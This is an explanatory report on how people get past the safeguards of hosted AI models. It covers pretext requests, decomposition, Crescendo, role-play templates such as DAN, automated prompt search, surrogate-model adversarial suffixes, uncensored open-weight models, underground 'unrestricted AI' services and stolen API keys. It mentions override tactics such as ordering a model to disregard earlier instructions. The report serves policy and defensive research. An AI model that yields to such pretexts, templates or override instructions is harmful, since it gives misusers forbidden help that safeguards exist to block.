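# How people actually get past the safeguards of hosted AI models: the evidence on real misuse

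## What routes are open to someone who wants a hosted model to do something forbidden?

A hosted model is an AI language model that people can reach only through its provider's website, app or API (the interface other software uses to send it requests). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. The provider keeps the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, on machines it controls, so it can see every request. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own hardware and alter them.

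Providers forbid some uses of hosted models, such as writing malware or planning a chemical attack, and build safeguards to prevent them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what those safeguards are meant to block. Researchers have published many jailbreaks, ranging from simple made-up excuses to inputs found through heavy computation. Policy on open-weight models depends partly on which jailbreaks people with harmful aims actually use. If misusers practice on downloadable models before they attack hosted ones, each open-weight release gives them a better practice target, but these releases matter much less if misusers mostly just lie to the hosted model.

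The methods are easiest to compare using a harmless example. Suppose a provider forbids its model to ever give out the recipe for a particular plum cake. The model learned the recipe in training, and a user wants it.

### What stands between the user and the recipe

The model's own training is one obstacle. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline, then use human or AI ratings of its replies as a reward signal. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account of current practice from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, acknowledges that this training changes how the model responds without removing what it knows. A model that declines a direct request may comply when someone rephrases it, splits it into steps or sets it in a different context.

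Safety classifiers are separate models that read the request, the reply or both, and block what they score as harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each watching for a particular harm. When one flags something, the company can add instructions that steer the reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. A classifier on the output looks for harmful content in the reply, whatever story the user told to get it. When Anthropic introduced its second generation of these classifiers, it reported that the first had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic was measuring its own product, though outside testers in July 2026 also found its models among the hardest to break.

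Classifiers can also block ordinary users' harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately refuses some requests that are probably innocent, a band it calls the safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives an example. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released that June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often.

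Providers also monitor what a user does over many conversations. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and reads the summaries together to find misuse that isn't apparent in any one of them. It also checks for unusual spikes in activity and tries to block fraudulent sign-ups. Providers can warn a user, end a session, close an account or, in severe cases, go to the police. A ban can't take back instructions the user has already obtained, but it makes further attempts harder.

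Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights. Providers of hosted models can add further defences and usually do, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a comparison of safeguards for the non-profit FAR.AI.

### The routes, roughly in order of effort

Academic surveys usually sort jailbreaks by what the attacker can see. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) makes the typical distinction between black-box attackers, who can only send prompts and read replies, and white-box attackers, who hold the weights and can compute on them or change them. To understand what misusers do, it is more useful to ask what each method requires of the person trying it.

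The easiest route is a **pretext request**, in which the user asks plainly for what she wants and gives a false reason. For example, she might ask for a bakery's recipe and claim that she owns the bakery and has lost her copy. This takes an ordinary account and no technical skill. The request has to get past the model's trained refusal, and when it does, it is because the reason would be a good one if it were true.

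False claims of authorisation cause the most trouble in computer security. In a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic counts breaking into systems and developing exploits as part of the daily work of security professionals. It says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model can't verify either from text. For Fable 5, Anthropic therefore aimed to block the whole category until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. A false claim of authorisation shouldn't help much against a classifier that blocks the request whatever the reason.

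Another route is **decomposition**, in which the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. If a fruit cake recipe were forbidden, she could ask which flours suit a heavy fruit cake, in another conversation how much fat such a cake needs, and later how long it should bake. She has to know roughly what the parts are and put them together without anyone checking the result. Each question is unlikely to trigger the model's trained refusal or a classifier that sees one exchange at a time, so the remaining safeguard is monitoring across conversations. The Frontier Model Forum warns that classifiers made by prompting a language model tend to miss harmful work when someone separates it into innocent-looking steps or spreads it over different accounts. To spread the work this way, the user has to open several accounts and keep them open.

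Crescendo, a similar method that Microsoft researchers described in 2024, stays inside a single conversation, starting with harmless questions and moving gradually towards the forbidden one. According to Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, Microsoft found that Crescendo could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

A user can try a **template jailbreak**, a reusable prompt that someone else may already have written and into which the user can insert any request. The prompt is often a role-play in which the model is told to speak as a character without rules. The best-known is DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which is aimed at ChatGPT. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) describes templates as particularly prevalent among the jailbreaks that communities share, and attributes this to their being effective and easy for people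 to read and understand.

A good jailbreak template is hard to write but trivial to paste. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks has separate scores for how much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack and how easily someone can get hold of the technique. The Frontier Model Forum kept both measures in the common framework it released in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) likens that framework to the severity scores that security teams give software flaws.

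A public template is easy on both counts, but the provider can read it too. Timm and colleagues reworded public techniques for their tests because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts in wide circulation. A user therefore needs a recent template. It also has to do more than change the model's manner, because an output classifier can recognise forbidden content whichever character the model is playing. Some templates disguise the wording of the request for this reason.

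A query-only tool can automate the search for a prompt that works. In one such tool, PAIR, a language model writes a prompt, sees the target's reply and writes a better version, over and over. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes another, TAP, which develops several prompts at once, scores them and discards the weak ones. The user needs enough skill to run someone else's code, a second model that will write attacks, and money for the queries. The user doesn't need to know whether a refusal or a classifier is blocking the request, because the tool keeps trying until it gets the forbidden answer. The provider logs every failed attempt under the user's account, so monitoring is probably the biggest obstacle to this route.

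Timm and colleagues measured the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by a crude method. They broke known techniques into 67 building blocks, combined them at random into 1,000 prompts, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Finding one cost about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the likely cost of finding one by this method above $14,000. These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They also leave out tools like PAIR that adapt to each reply, which the testers judged too expensive to run across so many prompts. Such tools can be particularly effective against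 the best-defended models.

**Surrogate optimisation.** This route keeps most failed attempts out of the provider's sight. The user downloads an open-weight model that is also trained to refuse the request, computes an input that gets it to comply, and then tries the same input on the hosted model. The result is usually an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string that a program adjusts bit by bit, using the open model's internals to see which changes make compliance more likely. The user needs the open model's weights, computing power and a working knowledge of machine learning, but sends the hosted model fewer queries, a benefit that *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, attributes to surrogates generally.

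An attack developed on a surrogate model may fail on the hosted one, because the hosted model may not refuse the same requests and is also protected by classifiers that the attacker has no copy of.

Surveys classify this method differently. *SoK* lists surrogates among black-box attacks, since the attacker never sees inside the target, while *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* calls the resulting prompts white-box, since computing them requires some model's weights. Both descriptions are accurate. This is the only route that uses an open-weight model to practise attacking a hosted one, so the argument about practice targets depends on it.

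**Switching models.** The user can also give up on this model and try one from another provider. FAR.AI expects an attacker whom one model refuses to try several others, which makes sense when one model can take more than a hundred times as much effort to break as another. Or the user can turn to an uncensored model, an open-weight model whose trained refusals someone has removed or weakened. The Frontier Model Forum reports that further training on harmful examples can undo refusals quickly, sometimes with only dozens of examples. A user who can't do that can look for a copy that someone else has altered. This may well take less work than computing a suffix, so the ranking of routes by effort is only rough at this end.

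Someone who switches to an open-weight model no longer faces a classifier or risks losing an account. They need hardware, their own or rented, and may have to accept worse answers, because the model may never have learned the information they want, or may make up something they can't tell from the real thing. Professionals also use open-weight models for convenience. Timm and colleagues had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro write harmful test requests, and used open-weight models to rate them because proprietary ones frequently refused.

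### Misusers, hobbyists and paid testers

Three sorts of people try these things, and there are good reasons to expect them to behave differently.

Someone misusing a model wants an answer to a particular request, and the jailbreak is extra work. They will stop at the first method that works and use any model that is capable enough. They don't need a technique that would also work on other forbidden requests, and they would prefer not to be noticed.

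A hobbyist wants the achievement of getting a model to give a forbidden answer. The newest and best-guarded model is therefore the most attractive target, and having an audience is part of the pleasure. In June 2026 SecurityWeek reported that a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator had posted screenshots on X as proof of having broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the post showed no jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. The two sides were using different standards, since a screenshot of a forbidden answer can be a complete success for a hobbyist even if the answer would be useless to a criminal.

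Whoever pays a tester sets the terms of the work. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Gleave names OpenAI and Anthropic as the only leading developers with concrete channels for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for outputs related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic has since opened one for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Testers have time, permission and often a reason to look for universal jailbreaks, because those worry providers most. That pushes them towards the more laborious routes, which a misuser may have no reason to try.

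The groups leak into one another, of course. A hobbyist's template is a misuser's tool as soon as it is public, and some people will belong to more than one group. But a record of what testers or hobbyists can do is weak evidence about what misusers bother to do, and each of the available kinds of evidence catches a different mix of the three:

- Jailbreak communities are the forums and chat servers where people swap prompts, mostly in the open.
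- Underground markets are where sellers advertise access to "unrestricted" AI, and researchers can examine both the advertisements and the goods.
- Providers' threat reports are the accounts that AI companies publish of misuse they have detected on their own services.
- Logs recovered from attackers' machines are records of what someone actually typed to a model, which investigators come across when they get access to the attacker's computer or server.
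- Red-teaming contests invite people to break guarded models under set rules; Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 19 public ones, from which the company draws the attacks it tests new models with.

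## What do people share in jailbreak communities?

The jailbreaks that people post openly are mostly templates, written in ordinary prose and often long. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large count of them, covering December 2022 to December 2023. Its success rates are for models that are now long out of date, but its findings on who posted and what they posted are still useful, because later studies are smaller or disclose less about their methods.

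### The first year of ChatGPT

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, most of them for ordinary purposes, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They found the Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest results for channels devoted to prompts.

The researchers relied on posters to identify jailbreaks. They took Reddit posts tagged as jailbreaks, everything in a Reddit forum dedicated to jailbreaking, and prompts that users of the website FlowGPT had tagged as jailbreaks. They found 1,405 jailbreaks, or 9.3% of the prompts they collected. As a check, three people separately labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

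The jailbreaks in this dataset are texts that somebody thought worth sharing. A request that relies on a false pretext usually serves one occasion, so people have little reason to post it. A collection of shared prompts will therefore be full of reusable templates even if most people who get past a model's refusals do it by lying.

Most of the posters were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average. The most prolific account, on Discord, posted 36 in about eight months and quickly moved from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to newer models such as GPT-4.

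Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people. They linked pairs of jailbreaks when few enough edits would turn one into the other, then used a standard algorithm to find densely linked groups. Over 90% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days and spread across seven sources. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary a prompt when it works and drop it when it doesn't. Their own tests support this only slightly, since prompts from the small clusters succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for those from the largest.

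The most widely spread cluster contained DAN and its close variants, which rely on role-play alone. Prompts in a cluster that the researchers call "Advanced" combine role-play with orders to disregard earlier instructions, claims that the user has special privileges, false statements about what the model can know, and demands that it invent an answer if it has none. These prompts averaged 934 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), against 426 for the DAN cluster. Other clusters set the request inside a fictional world, have two characters answer in opposite ways, or claim that the conversation is an exception to the usual rules. Longer prompts didn't work significantly better.

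Most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which makes them hard to filter out. All the large clusters consist of readable text that a person could have written by hand. Shen and colleagues describe no strings computed by an algorithm, but the best-known method for producing adversarial suffixes only came out in July 2023, more than halfway through their collection period.

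People wrote nearly all of these prompts for hosted models. FlowGPT required users to say which model a prompt was for, and 90% of its jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5. The best ChatGPT prompts also worked on open-weight models, with success rates of 95% on Vicuna and 97% on ChatGLM. Surrogate optimisation depends on transfer in the opposite direction, from open-weight models to hosted ones.

### How well the templates worked, and for how long

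To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy ruled out, such as fraud, malware and legal advice. They paired each question with five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters and ran every pairing five times on six models. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, an average of 69% with a jailbreak prompt, and nearly all of them with the most effective prompt. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

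The effect of templates varied widely by topic. On questions about illegal activity, they raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 5% to 52%. On political lobbying they lowered it from 97% to 90%, because some templates gave the model a role in which it refused. For many of the forbidden uses, a person who asked directly already had a good chance of an answer. The researchers counted a reply as a success if it answered the question specifically instead of refusing or evading it. I read a success as evidence that the model failed to refuse, but only as weak evidence that the answer would have helped a criminal.

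After OpenAI released a new version of GPT-3.5 in November 2023, the average success rate of the large clusters fell from 67% to 10%, and the best prompt reached only 48%. With some of the old templates attached, the new version refused even to do simple arithmetic, so Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the templates themselves. Light rewording brought the best prompt back up to 86%, so a template that had lasted for months and then failed almost overnight could be revived with little effort.

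Where people shared jailbreaks also changed during the year. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%, but those later figures come from FlowGPT alone, because data from the other two websites end by June 2023. Some Discord members asked one another not to post their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, and one cluster of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

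### What has changed since

The closest thing to a follow-up is *PrompTrend*, a 2025 preprint by Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues. From January to May 2025, their software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site for sharing code), X and security forums, filtering posts by keyword and then using a language model to judge their relevance. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub, 8% from security forums and none from X. That is a small number for five months, and it is hard to reconcile with their statement that about 2,800 unique vulnerabilities survive the filters out of 2.1 million posts a day.

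They rewrote the prompts in 71 ways, such as translating them, encoding them or adding emotional appeals, and tested the results on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models. About 2% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Comparing this with the 69% from 2023 doesn't show how far safeguards have improved, because many of the rewritings may have spoiled prompts that worked as posted. The results are more informative for comparing the rewritings with each other. Psychological framings, such as appeals to authority or to a crisis, did significantly better than technical disguises.

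Gasmi and colleagues rated none of the prompts as high risk. The highest score was 47 out of 100, and high risk begins at 67. But their score gives equal weight to potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity, so a crude but dangerous prompt that few people had noticed would score low.

Security companies have tracked the more criminal jailbreak communities, and they generally publish less about their samples. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a threat-intelligence group, says people discover techniques on the anonymous message board 4chan, work on them together on Discord and sell them through the messaging app Telegram. They use X for promotion, with links to the Discord groups. Aliapoulios calls his point about X more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data, and IT Brew gives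 no count of posts for any of the four platforms. His account does fit the older pattern, in which people worked on jailbreaks on Discord.

Bitsight, a security company, looked at forums, GitHub repositories, Telegram channels, direct messages and marketplace conversations from July 2025 to July 2026. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* describes the early copy-and-paste prompts as noisy, unverified and often ineffective. Some are still around, including a free ChatGPT prompt that one forum post advertised as active since 2023. Given what happened to the 2023 templates that November, the advertisement is poor evidence that the prompt still works. Stevens reports that users have moved on to disguising requests, trying several models and retrying automatically. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* adds that they also want private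 prompts, uncensored models and stolen credentials. Neither publication estimates how many people do any of this.

In June 2026, a week after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, another security company, ZeroFox, surveyed the reaction. Its *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes a handful of posts. One forum user asked whether anyone had tried a jailbreak on the new models and mentioned cheap prompts for sale on Telegram. A Telegram seller claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model, including the older Claude Opus 4.8. A Russian-speaking user claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model) within a day of release, and posted a demonstration.

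ZeroFox doesn't report testing any of these claims, and it found no Telegram offers for the two new models. Having the system prompt would not remove Fable 5's classifiers. The posts show that people on criminal forums want jailbreaks for new models immediately, and that others quickly claim to have one.

Security companies report growing discussion of jailbreaks. Group-IB tracked 251 jailbreak-related requests and sale listings on dark-web forums in the first nine months of 2025, almost twice its total for all of 2024. Dataconomy reported that another company, KELA, found a 52% rise in such discussion in 2024. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* draws on more than 7,400 posts about AI from underground forums and Telegram, covering jailbreaking among other topics. These companies sell protection against the threats they count, and the rise may partly reflect wider searching or growing interest in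 AI generally. The absolute numbers are also modest, given that FlowGPT alone had 405 jailbreaks in 2023 and the jailbreak forum on Reddit had about 13,500 members.

### What criminals on forums actually ask for

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that unstructured prompting was still the dominant pattern across cybercrime forums. People ask a model for malware or exploit code much as they would type a query into a search engine. They mostly don't plan the work or build it up from a specification, as professional developers now do with AI agents.

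When hosted models refuse, forum users compare providers and recommend those they find less strict. They also share experiences of getting banned and suggest splitting up a request (decomposition), for instance by asking for an explanation first and working towards code. Switching models and decomposition both take little skill. Check Point Research also saw more elaborate methods, including a packaged agent instruction file, but describes them as a newer development alongside the usual forum posts.

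Free templates seem to be getting scarcer. Other users told people who asked for Claude jailbreaks that easy public prompts had gone, that Reddit had banned the forums devoted to them, and that developing new ones was expensive because the accounts eventually get closed. These are only forum users' claims, and Check Point Research doesn't say how many posts made them. But they fit the rise in requests and listings that Group-IB counted, since people who can't find a working prompt for free have more reason to ask for one or pay.

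### What sharing is evidence of

A post shows that a technique was available to anyone who came across it, but not how many people copied it, whether it worked for them or what they asked the model afterwards. It is particularly weak evidence of harm, because many people want a jailbreak for reasons other than causing harm.

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in mid-2024 and questioned 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. About a quarter of these regular users had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or to find something out. Even rephrasing a refused question once would count as trying. Still, a quarter of regular users is far more people than the few hundred accounts that posted jailbreaks in 2023,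 so most people who try to get around a refusal presumably never post anything. PsyPost quotes a researcher who studied why people test chatbots' limits together as saying that users around the world share screenshots of failures on social media and in closed Discord channels.

Conversations are better evidence of use than posts, and Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed over two million of them in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. The sources included ordinary chats, hacking events at the DEF CON security conference, and a site where people shared their wildest ChatGPT conversations. They measured how improbable, varied and hard to read each conversation was, and found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal chats. Unreadable computed strings ought to stand out on these measures,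 so they can't have been common, although a few could go unnoticed in such a large sample.

Creo and colleagues identified jailbreaks automatically, counting one as successful if both the user's message and the reply scored as toxic. This method would miss a polite request for malware under a false pretext but would count a crude sexual exchange. They also read a sample from the hacking events and the sharing site, and found that most of it was people asking general questions or trying out what the model could do rather than jailbreaking.

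Some of the demand for jailbreaks, possibly a great deal of it, is for sexual and fictional content. Two of the large clusters of prompts in Shen and colleagues' data appeared only on FlowGPT, and their characteristic words include "explicit", "player" and "rpg" (role-playing game). When the researchers combined one of these prompts with a request for campaign emails, ChatGPT declined on the grounds that its role was to satisfy men's desires. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of 5.76 million chatbots on Character.AI, where users create characters to talk to, found that people mainly wanted romantic or sexual role-play and stories, often with unequal power between the characters and sometimes with explicit violence. Many hosted models restrict some of this content, which gives people with no interest in crime a reason to look for a jailbreak.

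The size of this share is unclear because none of these studies records what each poster wanted the output for. Public posts may also understate it. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit communities for AI companions, found that under 8% of the posts about relationships with chatbots were mainly about sex. It attributes this partly to forum rules against explicit material and people's reluctance to discuss sex with strangers.

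Some sharing is linked to harm. In *Say it's only fictional*, a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, Molas and Lopes (2024) examine how the far right jailbreaks AI tools. A novelist could use the pretext in the title in good faith, so an observer could not tell from the technique alone whether a user was an extremist or a novelist.

The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because capable misusers have the same reason to stay quiet as the Discord members of 2023. Check Point Research warns that skilled actors leave far fewer traces in open forums than people who ask for malware in a sentence. Its main example is VoidLink, advanced malware that it first attributed to a team. A single developer had built it in under a week with a commercial AI coding tool, which the researchers learned only because the developer had left internal working files exposed.

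## What is sold as jailbroken or unrestricted AI?

People who can't find a working jailbreak for free can buy one, or they can subscribe to a service whose seller claims to have removed the restrictions. Other sellers offer access to a hosted model through somebody else's account, which needn't involve a jailbreak.

### Prompts for sale

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic study of this market and covers its first year. The title is short for malicious applications of language models. The study searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for AI products advertised between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 25 adverts for 14 services among 13,353 listings.

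The oldest advert, from April 2023, offered CodeGPT for ten of the tokens Hack Forums members use as currency. CodeGPT was just a jailbreak prompt, and so was MakerGPT, which cost the same. When the researchers used the two prompts to ask for malware, the code compiled 29% of the time with CodeGPT and 11% with MakerGPT. They also found that free public jailbreaks could produce malicious output very similar to that of the paid services, so buyers were probably paying to avoid searching for a jailbreak themselves.

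Interest in getting round the big commercial models hasn't faded. In BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026), more than 77% of the sampled underground posts about AI are on this subject. The number of these posts jumped in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to a run of new models, including Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to BI.ZONE, the code that attackers get from a tricked model usually contains errors and fails to run, but a skilled person can still assemble the fragments into something that works.

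### How investigators find out what runs underneath

A service sold as an unrestricted model could be a new model that criminals have trained, an uncensored open-weight model, or a hosted model with a jailbreak prompt attached. The buyer usually sees only a chat window. Lin and colleagues obtained nine working products, two of which were jailbreak prompts, and identified the model behind each of the other seven.

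When a seller delivered source code, the researchers read it to see which model it called. For services that ran on websites, they inspected the traffic, which sometimes included the model's name. One seller had put a demonstration on Poe, a platform for building chatbots on top of existing models, and the page listed the model it used.

For three services, the researchers had only clues about the underlying model, so they trained a classifier to identify a model from its output. They sent the same malicious requests to six candidate models and used the 15,114 replies to train it. Its precision and recall were both 0.87. It could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled any other model, but its results for the three services agreed with the other clues.

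| Service | Price in 2023 | Model underneath | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | network traffic |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | hosting page |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | network traffic, classifier |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | source code |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 (OpenAI) | source code |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (OpenAI) | seller's statement, classifier |
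| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | an uncensored version of Llama 2 | software repository, classifier |

Six of the seven services ran on OpenAI's hosted models. Three of the four that Lin and colleagues describe as built on uncensored models used Davinci-002 or Davinci-003, older models that anyone could use through OpenAI's API. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT passed the buyer's request straight to these models with no jailbreak. When OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024, all three services stopped working. Only FreedomGPT used an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

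Lin and colleagues also found 198 free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that produced malware, phishing emails or scam websites on request. All but two ran on hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and 174 used GPT-3.5. This partly reflects which models the platforms offered. The researchers read or extracted the prompts behind 197 of them. The prompts' vocabulary was close to that of public template jailbreaks, and the researchers report no computed strings among them.

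A model provider can also investigate these services, because a service that uses its models has to hold accounts with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes Xanthorox, a toolkit whose sellers advertised it as a custom, privacy-preserving AI that they hosted themselves. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, which the sellers had jailbroken and connected to open-source tools so that Xanthorox could act as an agent. Google then disabled the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. Google doesn't explain how it made the link, but it was well placed to check whether Gemini was answering the requests.

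Google also says that criminals struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones instead. The only example it describes in detail is Xanthorox, and because Google sees misuse of its own model, it will find more services that use that model than services that use others.

### WormGPT as a brand name

The best-known name in this market, WormGPT, is still in use although the original product has closed. According to *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), the original went on sale on Hack Forums in June 2023 for roughly €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. Its makers closed it on 8 August, the day a journalist identified the person behind it, and complained of too much publicity.

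Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used. The last payment arrived on 12 September. If that date and the shutdown date are right, some customers were still paying a month after the service shut.

Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, bought access to two later services with the same name. Sellers had advertised them on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025, and both worked through a Telegram chatbot. He used jailbreaks to extract each one's instructions. The newer service's replies identified the model as Grok, which xAI hosts, and its instructions told the model to ignore its safeguards. A few days later the seller had added an order not to reveal the instructions. The older service's instructions told it not to answer like the standard version of Mixtral, an open-weight model from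 the French company Mistral AI. Simonovich thinks the seller may also have trained that model further on criminal material.

This is weaker evidence than source code or network traffic. A model can be wrong about its own identity, and a seller can write anything into the model's instructions. The Mixtral case is somewhat stronger because the bot also gave technical details that match Mixtral's design, although Mistral has published those details.

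It is still unclear whether WormGPT 4, a newer product, is a custom model or a jailbroken one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers WormGPT 4 and another tool, KawaiiGPT, to be purpose-built malicious models. But CyberInsider, reporting on the same research, describes WormGPT 4 as either heavily fine-tuned or persistently jailbroken. The difference matters for policy because a provider can cut off access to a jailbroken hosted model but not to a fine-tuned copy on the seller's own machine.

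BI.ZONE's figures also suggest that open-weight models now have a larger share of the market than in 2023. It estimates that about 30% of the "uncensored" models on offer are public models with a prompt already installed, and that the other 70% are open-source models fine-tuned to produce malicious content. BI.ZONE doesn't explain how it identified them. If it relied on sellers' claims, the 70% is probably too high, given that Xanthorox's sellers also claimed to have their own model.

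### Stolen and resold access

An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer's software to a provider. Anyone who has the key can send requests, which the provider charges to the customer. Companies often accidentally expose keys in public code, mobile apps or websites, and criminals search for them continuously. Session tokens, which keep users logged in, are also valuable because they let whoever has them use someone else's account.

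Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists three things that a thief gains from a stolen key. The thief can sell it, run attacks at somebody else's expense, and have the provider attribute the activity to the key's owner. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which it chose because they were notable, so they don't indicate how common stolen keys are among misusers generally. Several of the attackers used Claude in this way:

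- A French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029, spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. He or she had written software to find exposed keys, check that they worked and rotate between them, so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets.
- Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to leak it, took AI keys from companies they had broken into. They used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
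- A Russian-speaking criminal, GTG-50020, tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over its keys for several providers, then switched to them for further attacks. From the same infrastructure, the attacker went after about thirty AI companies in four days. The aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and every attempt failed.

Anthropic says the keys in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases came from its customers' systems and not its own.

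Someone using a stolen key faces the same trained refusals, and normally the same classifiers, as the customer who owns it. The key gives access to a less restricted model only if the provider has trusted that customer with one. Anthropic reports that some groups seek such access by targeting vendors, evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes.

For everyone else, stolen keys reduce the consequences of getting caught. If the provider bans the account, the owner loses access and the thief switches to another key. Someone with a supply of stolen keys can therefore risk failed attempts on the hosted model, and has less reason to practise on a surrogate model. The provider can still notice a pattern of failed attempts, no matter whose key is used.

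In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over one such operation, which used stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service. Businesses use this service to run OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the network, Storm-2139. Its creators wrote tools, its providers adapted them and supplied them to users, often at several price levels, and the users made images with them. The network collected exposed customer credentials from public sources and resold access, along with detailed instructions for producing forbidden content. A court order allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on.

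Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It alleges that the group used stolen keys and custom software to get past Microsoft's safeguards and generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. These are allegations, not a court's findings. The complaint says that four of the seven users Microsoft was suing made such images, and that the other three gained unlawful access but didn't appear to generate anything that broke the rules. Those three may have just wanted a good image generator for free.

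Storm-2139 sold customers access to an account and a way around the safeguards in one package, so they needed neither a key nor a jailbreak of their own. In the Anthropic cases, the two were mostly separate.

### What buyers want, and how often they are cheated

Some customers of resellers that offer discounted Claude access just want to pay less, or to use Claude from a place where they can't easily buy it. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that attackers regularly harvest keys from two platforms popular with people whose governments censor the internet. Sales of stolen access therefore don't show how many people misuse the models.

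There is also demand for forbidden output. The malicious chatbots that Lin and colleagues found on FlowGPT had been used an average of 10,603 times each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots. Some of that use will have come from curious people. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) finds that sellers of crime-oriented AI are concentrated on Telegram, but that many criminals no longer need them because they can run open-weight models themselves.

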